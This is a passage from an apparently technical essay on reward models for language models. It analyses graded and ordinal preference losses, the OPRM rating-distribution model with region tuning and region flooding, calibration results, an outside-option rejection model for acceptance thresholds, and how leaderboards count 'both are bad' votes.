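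The weak point is the translation of verbal grades into probabilities. In the earlier example of two letters that differ by one typo, if 99% of raters choose the clean letter and nearly all of them call it "slightly better", the average grade is about 0.6 but the choice probability is 0.99, so marginal unbiasedness fails. The soft-target loss is minimized at a gap of about 0.4, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss at a gap of 4.6. The smaller gap is arguably the better measure of the difference in quality, but it no longer predicts how often raters will choose the clean letter.

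Afsharrad and colleagues' model can represent a slight preference that all raters share. If raters are consistent, the learned cut points can be far apart relative to the noise, so a pair whose gap falls in the middle of the "slightly better" range will almost certainly get that label. This only works if raters are about equally consistent on all pairs, because the model has one noise level. The ordinal model is the better choice when "slightly better" reflects a small but obvious improvement, while Liu and colleagues' treatment is more natural when it reflects doubt about the winner.

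### Distances without a level

The margin, weighted, soft-target and ordinal losses depend on the two scores only through their difference $d$, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, as with plain preferences.

Learned cut points don't remove this freedom, because they divide a scale of gaps between responses rather than a scale of quality for single responses. A gap of zero means that the two responses are equally good, but both may be excellent or both dangerous. The same grade may also represent gaps of different sizes on different prompts, since raters may call one limerick "much better" than another when far less is at stake than in a medical answer.

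Wang and colleagues dropped the judgements that neither response was valid, which were the only ones about the absolute level of quality. Their best reward model began as a model trained on helpfulness ratings, whose scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, with 4 meaning perfectly helpful. After they trained it on graded preferences and extrapolated the change in its weights, its scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. They recommend the model trained on ratings for filtering by an absolute threshold, and the preference-trained one only for comparing responses to the same prompt.

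Meta was more optimistic. Its reward models' average scores rose with people's ratings on a seven-point scale, so it concluded that the models could score single responses even though they were trained on pairs of responses. But an average over many prompts can hide large errors the models make on particular prompts.

Meta trained its safety model on preferences and added a loss term that taught it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. With this term, the share of unsafe responses the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while the share of pairs it put in the right order rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar combination for general quality, in which a reward model is trained on preferences with grades of single responses as an additional constraint.

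## Reward models that predict a distribution over rating bins

Meta and Apple added a second term to the loss to tie their reward models' scores to quality levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (ICLR 2026) instead builds these levels into the model's output. Its *Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model* (OPRM) gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 rather than a single unbounded score. The researchers trained some versions on preferences alone and others on preferences plus the labels good, normal and bad, so comparing them helps show what each kind of data contributes.

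### From a prompt to nine probabilities

OPRM is an ordinary language model with no added layer. It scores one response at a time:

1. The prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator and supplies the criteria, the conversation and the response. For general data, the criteria are helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The prompt then asks for a score from 1 to 9, where 1–3 is bad, 4–6 is normal and 7–9 is good, and ends with the word "Score:".
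2. The language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the scoring program reads off the probabilities of the nine digits.
3. The program divides each of these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

$$p(i) = \frac{P(\text{next token is } i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{9} P(\text{next token is } j)}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.63 to the digit 8, 0.27 to the digit 7 and 0.10 to tokens that aren't digits. Dividing the two digit probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.7 for a rating of 8 and 0.3 for a rating of 7.

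A conventional reward model has to learn its output layer from preference data. OPRM's output layer has already learned from ordinary text how people use digits, and the prompt specifies which digits indicate a good response. OPRM can therefore make a reasonable guess at a response's quality before any training on preferences. It is also fast because it runs on standard software for serving language models. In the OPRM paper's timing test, it took 2.1 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size.

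### The probability that one response outscores another

During training, the model rates the chosen and rejected responses separately, which gives two distributions, $p_c$ and $p_r$. The formula then treats the two ratings as independent draws from these distributions. The probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating is

$$P(s_c > s_r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j<i} p_r(j)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

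Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.7 on 8 and 0.3 on 7, while the rejected one has 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 6. If the chosen response gets an 8, it always scores higher. If it gets a 7, it scores higher only when the rejected one gets a 6. The probability that it scores higher is therefore $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$, and the loss is 0.20. The remaining 0.18 is the probability that both get a 7, which the loss treats the same as a lower score for the chosen response.

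The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the same idea in which scores are continuous and the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution. Other continuous distributions would generally require random sampling to compute the probability that one response scores higher than the other, so the researchers use nine fixed ratings and compute it exactly as a sum.

If training moves some of the chosen response's probability from one rating to the next higher one, the chance of winning rises by that amount times the rejected response's probability on the lower rating. In the example, moving 0.1 from 7 to 8 raises the chance of winning from 0.82 to 0.88. The paper concludes that training pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. However, the push disappears where the distributions don't overlap. Moving 0.1 from 8 to 9 doesn't change the chance of winning,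 because the rejected response has no probability on 8.

### What the preferences still leave open

Subtracting five from every rating in the example gives the chosen response ratings of 3 and 2 and the rejected one ratings of 2 and 1. The chosen response's chance of winning is still 0.82, so the loss is the same for a pair of mostly good responses as for a pair of bad ones.

The loss doesn't determine the distances between ratings either. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.7 on a rating of 9 and 0.3 on 5, while the rejected one has 0.6 on 5 and 0.4 on 1. The chosen response's chance of winning is again 0.82, because the formula depends only on which rating is higher, but the gap between the mean ratings is now 4.4 points instead of 1.1.

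Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a rating is bounded, so the original pair can move up by only one point before it reaches the top of the scale. But the ends of the scale are the same for every prompt, and training pushes the winner up and the loser down whether both responses are excellent or both are dangerous. This training alone would make the middle of the scale mean roughly an even chance of winning, like the score of 0 in Sun and colleagues' classifier. Any further meaning in a 5 comes from the prompt and from what the language model had already learned about digits and quality.

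The loss also penalizes uncertainty about the absolute level of the ratings. Suppose the model has good evidence that A is one point better than B, but can't tell whether they deserve 8 and 7 or 3 and 2. If it gives A equal chances of 8 and 3, and B equal chances of 7 and 2, the formula gives A only a 75% chance of winning, because it treats the ratings as independent. Putting all the probability on either 8 and 7 or 3 and 2 would reduce the loss to zero. The paper describes the spread of the distribution as a measure of the model's confidence, but after this kind of training a narrow spread doesn't show that the model has good evidence about the level.

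### Turning the distribution into one score

OPRM scores a response by the mean of its distribution, called the *expected score*. In the first example, this is 7.7 for the chosen response and 6.6 for the rejected one, while the most likely digits are 8 and 7. Using the most likely digit as the score instead lowered benchmark results by 8.7 to 17.5 percentage points, mainly because it produced many ties.

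The expected score assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, which the training loss does not. Ranking two responses by expected score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by which is more likely to get the higher rating. Suppose response A has a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 1, while response B is certain to get a 5. A has a 60% chance of getting the higher rating, but its expected score is only 4, so OPRM would rank B first.

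For an acceptance threshold, a developer could instead add up the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9. In the first example, this gives the chosen response a 100% chance of being good and the rejected one a 60% chance. The total depends on where the good bin starts, but not on how far apart the digits are. Another option, which the paper proposes for future work, is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the expected score. A response with a 100% chance of a 6 would then beat one with an even chance of a 9 or a 3.

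### Region tuning

The labels good, normal and bad can provide the level that preferences lack. *Region tuning* changes the loss so that only ratings in the labelled bins count:

$$P = \sum_{i \in \text{bin of chosen}} p_c(i) \sum_{\substack{j \in \text{bin of rejected} \\ j < i}} p_r(j)$$

Suppose the chosen response in the first example has the label good and the rejected one the label normal. The chosen response is certain to fall between 7 and 9, but the rejected one has only a 0.4 chance of falling between 4 and 6, so the result is 0.4 instead of 0.82. After the five-point shift, the chosen response has no chance of a good rating and the result is 0. The two cases now have very different losses, 0.92 for the first and infinity for the second. (In practice the second loss would be large but finite, because a language model never gives a digit a probability of exactly 0.)

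When the labels differ, every rating in the higher bin beats every rating in the lower one, so the formula reduces to a product:

$$P = P_c(\text{good}) \times P_r(\text{normal})$$

The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for each response. On these pairs, region tuning is therefore the same as training an ordinary three-class classifier. The preference matters only when both responses have the same label. If both responses in the first example were labeled good, the result would be $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, the chance that the chosen response gets an 8 and the rejected one a 7.

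The product also explains why the researchers were dissatisfied with region tuning. The product depends on how much probability lies in the correct bin, but not on where in the bin it lies. Moving the chosen response's score from 7 to 9 doesn't change the loss, so training stops pushing the two responses apart once both are in their bins.

### Region flooding

The proposed solution, *region flooding*, also counts some combinations of ratings outside the labelled bins. The possible combinations form a grid of 81 cells, with the chosen response's rating on one axis and the rejected response's on the other. For the labels good and normal, region tuning counts a square of nine cells, which region flooding expands into a triangle.

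The paper illustrates the triangles in a diagram without giving a formula, and describes them as being of consistent size. The smallest triangles that fit this description and contain the squares have 15 cells each, so the rules are probably these:

| Labels (chosen, rejected) | Region tuning counts | Region flooding probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| Good, normal | Chosen 7–9, rejected 4–6 | Rejected at least 4, chosen higher |
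| Normal, bad | Chosen 4–6, rejected 1–3 | Chosen at most 6, rejected lower |
| Good, bad | Chosen 7–9, rejected 1–3 | Chosen at least 4 points higher |

Under these rules, the first example with the labels good and normal again gives 0.82, and the shifted version still gives 0. Moving 0.1 of the chosen response's probability from 7 to 8 raises the result to 0.88, whereas with region tuning it stayed at 0.4. The rules therefore restore the incentive to separate the two responses, and the loss still depends on the level.

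The disadvantage of region flooding is that it pushes predictions less strongly towards the correct bin. In the example, the rejected response is labelled normal, but the model gives it a 60% chance of a good rating. The loss for this error is 0.20 with region flooding, compared with 0.92 with region tuning.

The triangles can also distort the probabilities. Suppose raters call a kind of response good 70% of the time and normal 30% of the time, and always prefer it to a bad response that the model rates 1. Region tuning has its lowest loss when the model predicts these same probabilities for good and normal. With the triangles in the table, a rating of 5 satisfies both labels, since it is four points above 1 and no higher than 6. The model can therefore reach a loss of zero by rating the response 5 with certainty, even though 5 means normal and most raters call the response good.

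In the researchers' tests, removing the flooding lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 1.0 to 2.9 points, with the largest losses on responses of similar quality. They didn't publish a calibration figure for region tuning without flooding, so it is unclear whether flooding made the absolute scores less accurate even as it improved how the model ranked responses.

Pairs without labels can use the original formula, which counts every combination in which the chosen response has the higher rating. A developer can therefore label part of a dataset and train on all of it.

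### Order on four benchmarks

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 preference pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, two parts of the PPE benchmark, and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. One part of PPE tests agreement with preferences, and the other uses questions with checkable answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without quality labels and then with labels and region flooding.

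| Model size | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87.8 → 86.2 | 61.1 → 62.3 | 61.3 → 62.4 | 71.5 → 70.1 |
| 14B | 89.3 → 87.3 | 63.0 → 63.4 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 73.8 → 72.8 |
| 32B | 91.3 → 88.9 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 66.1 → 67.3 | 75.6 → 74.8 |
| 72B | 89.3 → 89.1 | 65.1 → 65.3 | 64.3 → 66.4 | 73.5 → 74.2 |

The labels raised all eight PPE scores but lowered all four RewardBench scores and three of the four RMB scores. The benchmark average fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 points for the largest.

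The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o's labels are reliable for tasks with checkable answers and noisy for others. The RewardBench results by category don't fit this well, because nearly all the loss is in reasoning, which covers mathematics and coding problems, where the labels should be most reliable. Accuracy there fell from 96.7% to 88.4% for the 32B model and from 96.2% to 84.6% for the 14B model, while no other category fell by more than 1.6 points for any model. Yet the same labels improved accuracy on PPE's mathematics questions at all four model sizes. Material from RewardBench is known to have leaked into training data, so the higher scores without labels may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

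The paper's abstract reports gains of 2.9 to 7.4 points over earlier reward models. These figures match the gaps between the 32B model without labels and the strongest and weakest of nine published models, which had different base models and training data. In a fairer comparison, the same 32B Qwen model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks. Predicting a distribution therefore seems to slightly improve how the model ranks responses, even without labels.

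#### Plain classification and different bins

To find out whether the labels alone explained the results, the researchers trained two ordinary classifiers on the same data. One scored each response by its most likely label and averaged only 54.3% over the four benchmarks. It can give only three different scores, so it produces many ties. Its 43.9% on PPE preferences is worse than guessing, which suggests that ties counted as errors. The other classifier gave bad, normal and good the values 2, 5 and 8 and took the weighted average. It scored 70.6%, compared with 73.9% for region flooding. (The paper's text swaps the two classifiers, but its table is clear.)

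The paper attributes the 3.3-point difference to region flooding, which can use preference data to learn which of two good responses is better. A classifier trained only to predict labels can't learn this, so a classifier with an added preference loss, like Meta's safety model, would have been a closer comparison. The paper also claims that region flooding is better calibrated than classification, but it reports only accuracy for this comparison. A plain classifier might therefore do as well for a developer who mainly needs the level.

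Another experiment moved the boundaries between the bins. The scale now ran from 0 to 9, with 0–3 for bad, 4–5 for normal and 6–9 for good. No benchmark result changed by more than 0.5 points, and the average was 73.8% instead of 73.9%. The paper concludes that the method is robust to the choice of bins. This is true of how the model ranks responses, which is all that these benchmarks measure. But a 6 meant normal on the original scale and good on the new one, so a developer who switched bins would have to reset any acceptance threshold.

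#### Use in training

None of these experiments trained a language model on OPRM's scores. OPRM's limited range could slow the training of a strong language model, because of the problem with nearly equal scores that Razin and colleagues identified. If almost all the language model's responses to a prompt deserve an 8 or a 9, their expected scores will be close together, whereas a Bradley-Terry model's scores are unbounded and can spread the same responses further apart.

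### Role-play with expert labels

The role-play experiment tested whether more careful labels would help. The researchers trained a 7B model on 31,000 expert-labelled role-play examples and an equal amount of unlabelled general preference data. The test set had 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each.

| Method | Pairs in the right order | Top response is good | Top response is not bad | Bottom response is bad |
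|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 68.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 86.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by labels | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 87.2 |
| OPRM without labels | 74.4 | 54.1 | 56.1 | 87.8 |
| OPRM with region flooding | **75.8** | **55.8** | **59.3** | **89.9** |

The weighted Bradley-Terry model is a useful comparison because it uses the same labels. It multiplies the loss by 1 if the two responses have the same label, by 3 if the labels are adjacent and by 10 if one response is good and the other bad. Region flooding did better on every measure, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. It also came first on every measure when the models were trained only on the role-play data, but by a smaller margin.

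The unlabelled general data helped more than the choice of loss. It raised the average of the four measures by 4.8 points for region flooding and by 2.8 points for the plain Bradley-Terry model. For a team with a limited budget, this supports labelling examples from its own field and adding public preference data from elsewhere.

The experts rated 25.5% of randomly picked responses good and 68.7% bad, which leaves only about 6% for normal. They were in effect using the three-category scale to make a yes-or-no judgement.

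Although the labels are absolute, the four measures depend only on the order of the scores within each question. Even with region flooding, the top-scoring response was bad for 41% of questions, perhaps because some questions had no acceptable response. To test an acceptance threshold, the researchers would have to report how many bad responses scored above a fixed value, such as 7, and how many good ones scored below it.

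### Evidence that the scores have a level

A calibration test on RewardBench is more informative about the level. For each response, the test groups the nine ratings into bad, normal and good, and compares the resulting probabilities with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. It measures the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

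| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM-32B without labels | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM-32B with region flooding | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The quality labels raised the 32B model's accuracy by 9.9 points in the calibration test but lowered it by 2.4 points on RewardBench, where the model put 91.3% of pairs in the right order without labels and 88.9% with them. The paper doesn't define accuracy in the calibration test, but it is probably the share of responses for which the most likely bin matches the label. If so, the labels made the model slightly worse at ordering responses and much better at predicting their quality level. The paper says that region flooding improved ranking here, but its own pair accuracies contradict this.

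The paper also says that region flooding prevents overconfidence. If each model's predicted probabilities were too high in every group of predictions, as is common for language models, the ECE equals the mean predicted probability of the most likely bin minus the accuracy. The mean predicted probabilities would then be about 96%, 92% and 96% for the three models. The model with region flooding would have been about as confident as untrained Qwen, though it was right far more often. A low ECE that comes from better accuracy is still valuable, but it may not stay low on harder prompts.

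Preference training alone raised the accuracy from 69.6% to 81.0%, although preferences only show which response is better, not how good either one is. This may be partly because RewardBench typically pairs a correct or helpful response with a clearly worse one, so many winners are good and many losers are bad. A model that has learned to rate winners higher and losers lower will therefore put many responses in the right bin. It would be less accurate on pairs in which both responses are good.

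#### Very good and very bad responses

In another test, experts selected 100 good responses and 100 bad ones, judging them on factual accuracy, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. OPRM without labels generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Region flooding moved the scores further apart, to between 7 and 9 for the good responses and between 1 and 3 for the bad ones.

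This is the most direct evidence that an OPRM score has a similar meaning for different prompts, since a single threshold separated most of the good responses from most of the bad ones. But the test was easy. The experts chose responses that were clearly good or clearly bad, so a model that could recognise only extremes would pass, while an acceptance threshold matters most for responses near the boundary.

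The paper also gives scores for three pairs of responses, which allow a comparison with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size:

| Response | Bradley-Terry | OPRM without labels | OPRM with region flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a rectangle, correct | 0.03 | 7.04 | 8.06 |
| Area of a rectangle, wrong | −2.70 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Rule about powers, preferred | −0.96 | 7.85 | 8.03 |
| Rule about powers, rejected | −0.39 | 3.84 | 2.05 |
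| Grammar question, correct with a long explanation | 0.24 | 8.08 | 8.81 |
| Grammar question, correct with a short explanation | −1.12 | 6.76 | 8.14 |

In the last pair, as in the first Mont Blanc example, both answers are good but one explains more. The Bradley-Terry model gives the shorter grammar answer −1.12 and a muddled answer about powers −0.39, so no threshold on its scores could accept the grammar answer and reject the muddled one. OPRM without labels puts the shorter grammar answer well above the muddled one but just outside the good bin, perhaps because preference training lowers the score of the losing answer even when it is correct. OPRM with region flooding rates both grammar answers as clearly good.

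The question about powers is whether $(x^y)^z$ always equals $(x^z)^y$. The rejected answer says no, for the absurd reason that $yz$ might not equal $zy$. The preferred answer says yes and gets 8.03 with region flooding, but it wrongly claims that the rule holds for every non-zero $x$. For $x = -1$, $y = 2$ and $z = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1 (if the square root of −1 is $i$). A strict mathematician might call this answer normal or even bad, while a teacher whose pupils only use positive numbers might call it good. The researchers chose these three pairs to illustrate what the method can do, so the pairs don't show how often it succeeds.

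### GPT-4o as the standard

GPT-4o assigned most of the training labels for general data and helped verify the test labels. The calibration test can't detect mistakes that GPT-4o makes in both sets of labels. Suppose GPT-4o labels 80% of a set of tax answers good, while tax advisers would accept only 50%. A reward model that has learned GPT-4o's standard will predict about 80%. Its calibration error will be close to zero against GPT-4o's labels and about 30 percentage points against the advisers'.

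The human checks reduce this risk, especially when people can compare a response with a known answer. For an essay or advice, a person who sees GPT-4o's label first may accept it unless it is obviously wrong. Ratings from people who hadn't seen GPT-4o's labels would be better evidence.

The model trained without GPT-4o's good, normal and bad labels provides a partly independent check. Its accuracy of 81.0% suggests that the prompt and the language model's existing knowledge already provide much of the level. But it was still trained on UltraFeedback, whose preferences derive from GPT-4's scores. RewardBench's contamination could also make all the trained models look more accurate and better calibrated than they would be on new prompts.

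The ECE also averages over all the prompts in the test. Suppose the model gives every response an 80% chance of being good, but 60% of the responses to tax questions and 100% of the limericks are actually good. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall ECE is 0, even though the model's estimate is 20 points too high for tax questions and 20 points too low for limericks.

The published results support only the claim that training on quality labels makes a reward model reproduce the labeller's standard on average. They don't show that the standard is correct or the same for every kind of prompt. ritzzai's *OPRM*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists eight trained models, one with and one without region flooding at each size. A developer could have specialists rate a few hundred new responses from each field, including many borderline ones, and compute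 the calibration error at each cut point for each field.

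## Adding a fixed reference to preference data

Preferences leave one constant undetermined for each prompt, so a developer who wants an acceptance threshold needs another judgement to fix it. The usual comparison can supply that judgement if it includes an *outside option*, a choice that lets the rater reject every response. Rejections show where the responses lie relative to a standard outside the pair, which a forced choice between A and B can't do.

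### Rejection as a choice with a score of 0

Rho and Lee adapt a model by the economist Daniel McFadden, which describes how people pick one option from several. Suppose a rater sees $J$ responses to prompt $x$. Response $i$ has a value of $u_i$ to the rater, and rejecting all the responses has a value of $C(x)$. The rater perceives each value with some random noise and picks the option that seems best. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the difference between any two of them logistic, then

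$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{C(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{u_j}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{C(x)}$ and writing $r_i = u_i - C(x)$ gives

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}}$$

The 1 in each denominator is $e^0$, so rejecting everything has a score of 0. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves $e^{r_i}$, and therefore

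$$r_i = \log\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

A response's score is the log-odds that the rater chooses it over rejecting everything. Here are the predictions for two pairs:

| Scores of A and B | Chooses A | Chooses B | Rejects both | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 2.7 to 1 |
| −3 and −4 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 2.7 to 1 |

Raters who don't reject the pair choose A 73% of the time in both rows, as in the Bradley-Terry model. But subtracting 4 from both scores now changes the fit. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to what the rater did, so a rejection adds 1.55 to the loss in the first row and 0.07 in the second.

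The zero point is specific to each prompt, because $C(x)$ depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee expect raters to demand more of a factual answer than of a piece of creative writing, and they never estimate $C(x)$ separately. If a tax answer and a limerick both score 2, raters are equally likely to find each one acceptable by the standard for its own kind of task, but the two may differ in quality. The scores are therefore enough for deciding whether to show a response, but not for picking the best tenth of a mixed dataset. They are also still measured in units of the raters' inconsistency, so the outside option supplies a zero without a meaningful unit, the reverse of willingness to pay.

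This zero point also shifts if raters' standards change. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes on unchanged models became more common over time.

The zero can also depend on how many responses a rater sees at once. In Rho and Lee's model, every response has its own independent noise, so each extra response is another chance for the rater to like something. Raters accept a lone response with a score of 0 half the time. With two such responses, the formula predicts that raters will reject both only a third of the time. But if the two are nearly identical, a rater who dislikes one will dislike the other, and the rejection rate will stay near a half. A model fitted to pairs like this would give both responses a score of −0.69, which counts as unacceptable, even though raters accept them about half the time. Rho and Lee regard the independence assumption as a tolerable approximation.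 But samples from one language model are often very similar, so I would want the data to include some responses rated alone as a check.

People may also decline to choose for reasons unrelated to quality. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) notes that an outside option with a constant value amounts to a fixed threshold of acceptability. It proposes a rival model in which rejection also depends on whether one option is clearly the best. A rater torn between two excellent letters might press "neither" to avoid deciding, and the formula above would then lower both scores. A separate button for ties would help, but the formula would need another term for it.

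### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, using simulated raters. They trained a very small language model (270 million parameters) to write positive reviews, gave it the openings of negative ones, and had it write two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored every continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The researchers then added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a fixed 0 for the outside option, and recorded the option with the highest result as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

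They then used the reward model to pick the best of several samples, and counted a false acceptance whenever the chosen sample scored above 0 but the classifier labeled it negative. False acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the chosen samples improved. Rho and Lee prove that this should happen on hard prompts, where the language model almost never writes an acceptable response.

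Their remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. They generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and kept the hard prompts, those for which the reward model accepted significantly fewer than 5% of the responses. If $F(s)$ is the share of responses to hard prompts that score $s$ or less, the threshold $\tau_N$ for the best of $N$ samples satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

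If 2% of responses to hard prompts score above 0, the best of 16 would pass a threshold of 0 about 28% of the time. Raising the threshold until 0.13% of single responses exceed it brings that rate back to 2%. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 for 16 samples and 0.75 for 32.

The system generates 16 samples, stops if the best one passes, and otherwise generates 16 more. Rho and Lee also tried a faster version that keeps the threshold at 0. (The counts below add up to 2,000 in each row, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts.)

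| Method | Good, passed | Bad, passed | Bad, stopped | Good, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, raised threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |

The raised threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. It also rejected about a third of the good responses, 548 compared with 74 before. A customer-service chatbot with this setting would hand 44% of its conversations to a human, mostly when it already had an acceptable answer. The share of bad responses among those that pass fell by less than 70%, from 12.0% to 5.6%, because far fewer responses pass overall.

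This comparison doesn't really test the outside option, because the baseline appears to use the same reward model and learned zero. The first row is more informative. Ordinary best-of-32 has no threshold, so it would show all 2,000 winners, including 387 bad ones. Withholding winners that scored below 0 removed 177 of the bad ones and only 74 of the 1,613 good ones, so the learned zero was useful. However, a Bradley-Terry model with a threshold chosen from a few hundred labelled responses might have done as well, and the comparison doesn't include one.

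The faster version cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds because it often stopped after the first batch. It let through slightly more bad responses than best-of-32 did.

These results may not fully carry over to ordinary chatbot responses. The simulated raters matched the model's assumptions exactly, including the shape of the noise. They also applied the same zero to every prompt, so the experiment did not test the idea that standards of acceptability differ between prompts. A small model can also read sentiment from the wording of a review much more easily than it can tell whether advice about a rash is correct. The test was hard in one respect, because the noise was so large that a simulated rater shown two thoroughly negative reviews still accepted one of them 42% of the time. I take the experiment as evidence that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold. It is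 an open question whether people reject responses consistently enough for the procedure to work on real data.

### How datasets and leaderboards discard rejections

Rho and Lee warn developers against removing some of the rejections when there seem to be too many, because this shifts every score. Dropping half of the rejections adds log 2, or 0.69, to each score. A response that raters accept 40% of the time on its own should score −0.41, but would instead score 0.29 and seem acceptable. Dropping all the rejections removes the zero, leaving an ordinary preference dataset.

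That is what happened to HelpSteer2-Preference when Wang and colleagues excluded the judgements that neither response was valid. They probably excluded few, since fewer than 10% of the pairs ended up with under three usable judgements, and some of those were pairs that raters had skipped. "Valid" is also a low standard, because the option was for pairs so bad that naming a winner was pointless. Even with these judgements included, a reward model would have learned only the threshold for hopeless responses, which is some way below the threshold for good ones.

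Leaderboards based on public votes usually keep votes that reject both responses, but treat them as ties. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked visitors to compare language models that ten AI agents had trained. Of the 1,291 votes that passed their checks in the first round, 129 were "both are bad". Following Arena.ai's leaderboard, they counted each of these as half a win for each side, the same as a tie.

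Suppose 60 visitors prefer model A, 20 prefer model B and 20 reject both. If each rejection counts as half a win for each model, A gets 70% of the votes and a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85 over B. Leaving the rejections out gives 75% and a gap of 1.10, so counting them makes the models look closer. The half-win scores would be the same if those 20 visitors had called both answers excellent and voted for a tie.

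There is some evidence that even ordinary draws are a poor indicator of whether two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) processed votes from three public arenas in the order they arrived, predicting each result before updating the scores. Skipping the updates for draws improved the predictions by about 1% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the scoring system, even though draws were still among the results being predicted. Skipping the same number of votes at random made no difference. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between two models' scores barely predicted draws. The study distinguishes only wins, losses and draws, so the results don't show whether draws between two bad answers behave like draws between two good ones.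 Still, if draws mostly reflect the prompt, it is a mistake to treat them as evidence that the models are equal, and this seems especially true of "both are bad" votes.

A leaderboard can also get a fixed reference from a model that doesn't change. Huang and colleagues centre their ratings on 1,000, so the ratings would not have changed if all ten models had improved equally between the two rounds of voting. They therefore entered NVIDIA's own version of the same base model in both rounds. After adjusting for length and formatting, eight of the ten models improved relative to this reference in the second round. The reference makes the two rounds comparable, but how good a model must be to beat it depends on how good the reference is.

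### Whether ratings and preferences agree

Ratings provide more information about absolute quality than rejections do, because the rater judges every response separately. A rater who picks A over both B and the outside option doesn't reveal whether B is acceptable. But combining ratings with preferences makes sense only if both measure roughly the same thing.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) independently collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of responses from a small language model. People and GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 and compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response in a pair had the higher rating.

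| Result for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and preferences give the same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives "equal", the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that ratings and preferences disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements are in the middle row and need not be contradictions, because two good answers can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better, as in the first Mont Blanc example. *TrustJudge* also counts such pairs as inconsistencies when it tests LLM judges. When both methods produced a winner, people's ratings and preferences agreed on 66% of pairs and GPT-3.5's on 62%.

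Those figures are still low, but people also disagree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's preferences with the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side answered "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table's first column the same way gives 63.1%. Much of the apparent conflict between ratings and preferences could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. Both numbers are modest, since randomly shuffling the table's answers would give about 56%.

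In HelpSteer2, by contrast, ratings and preferences agreed closely, probably in part because the same raters gave both in one sitting. Collecting them this way is probably best for a team that wants the two to be consistent, but a team that wants to use each to check the other should collect them separately.

Some differences between the methods seem to be real. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, raters comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who saw them separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Wang and colleagues report that preferences inferred from ratings worked comparatively poorly as training data for Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people look for different things when rating and when comparing.

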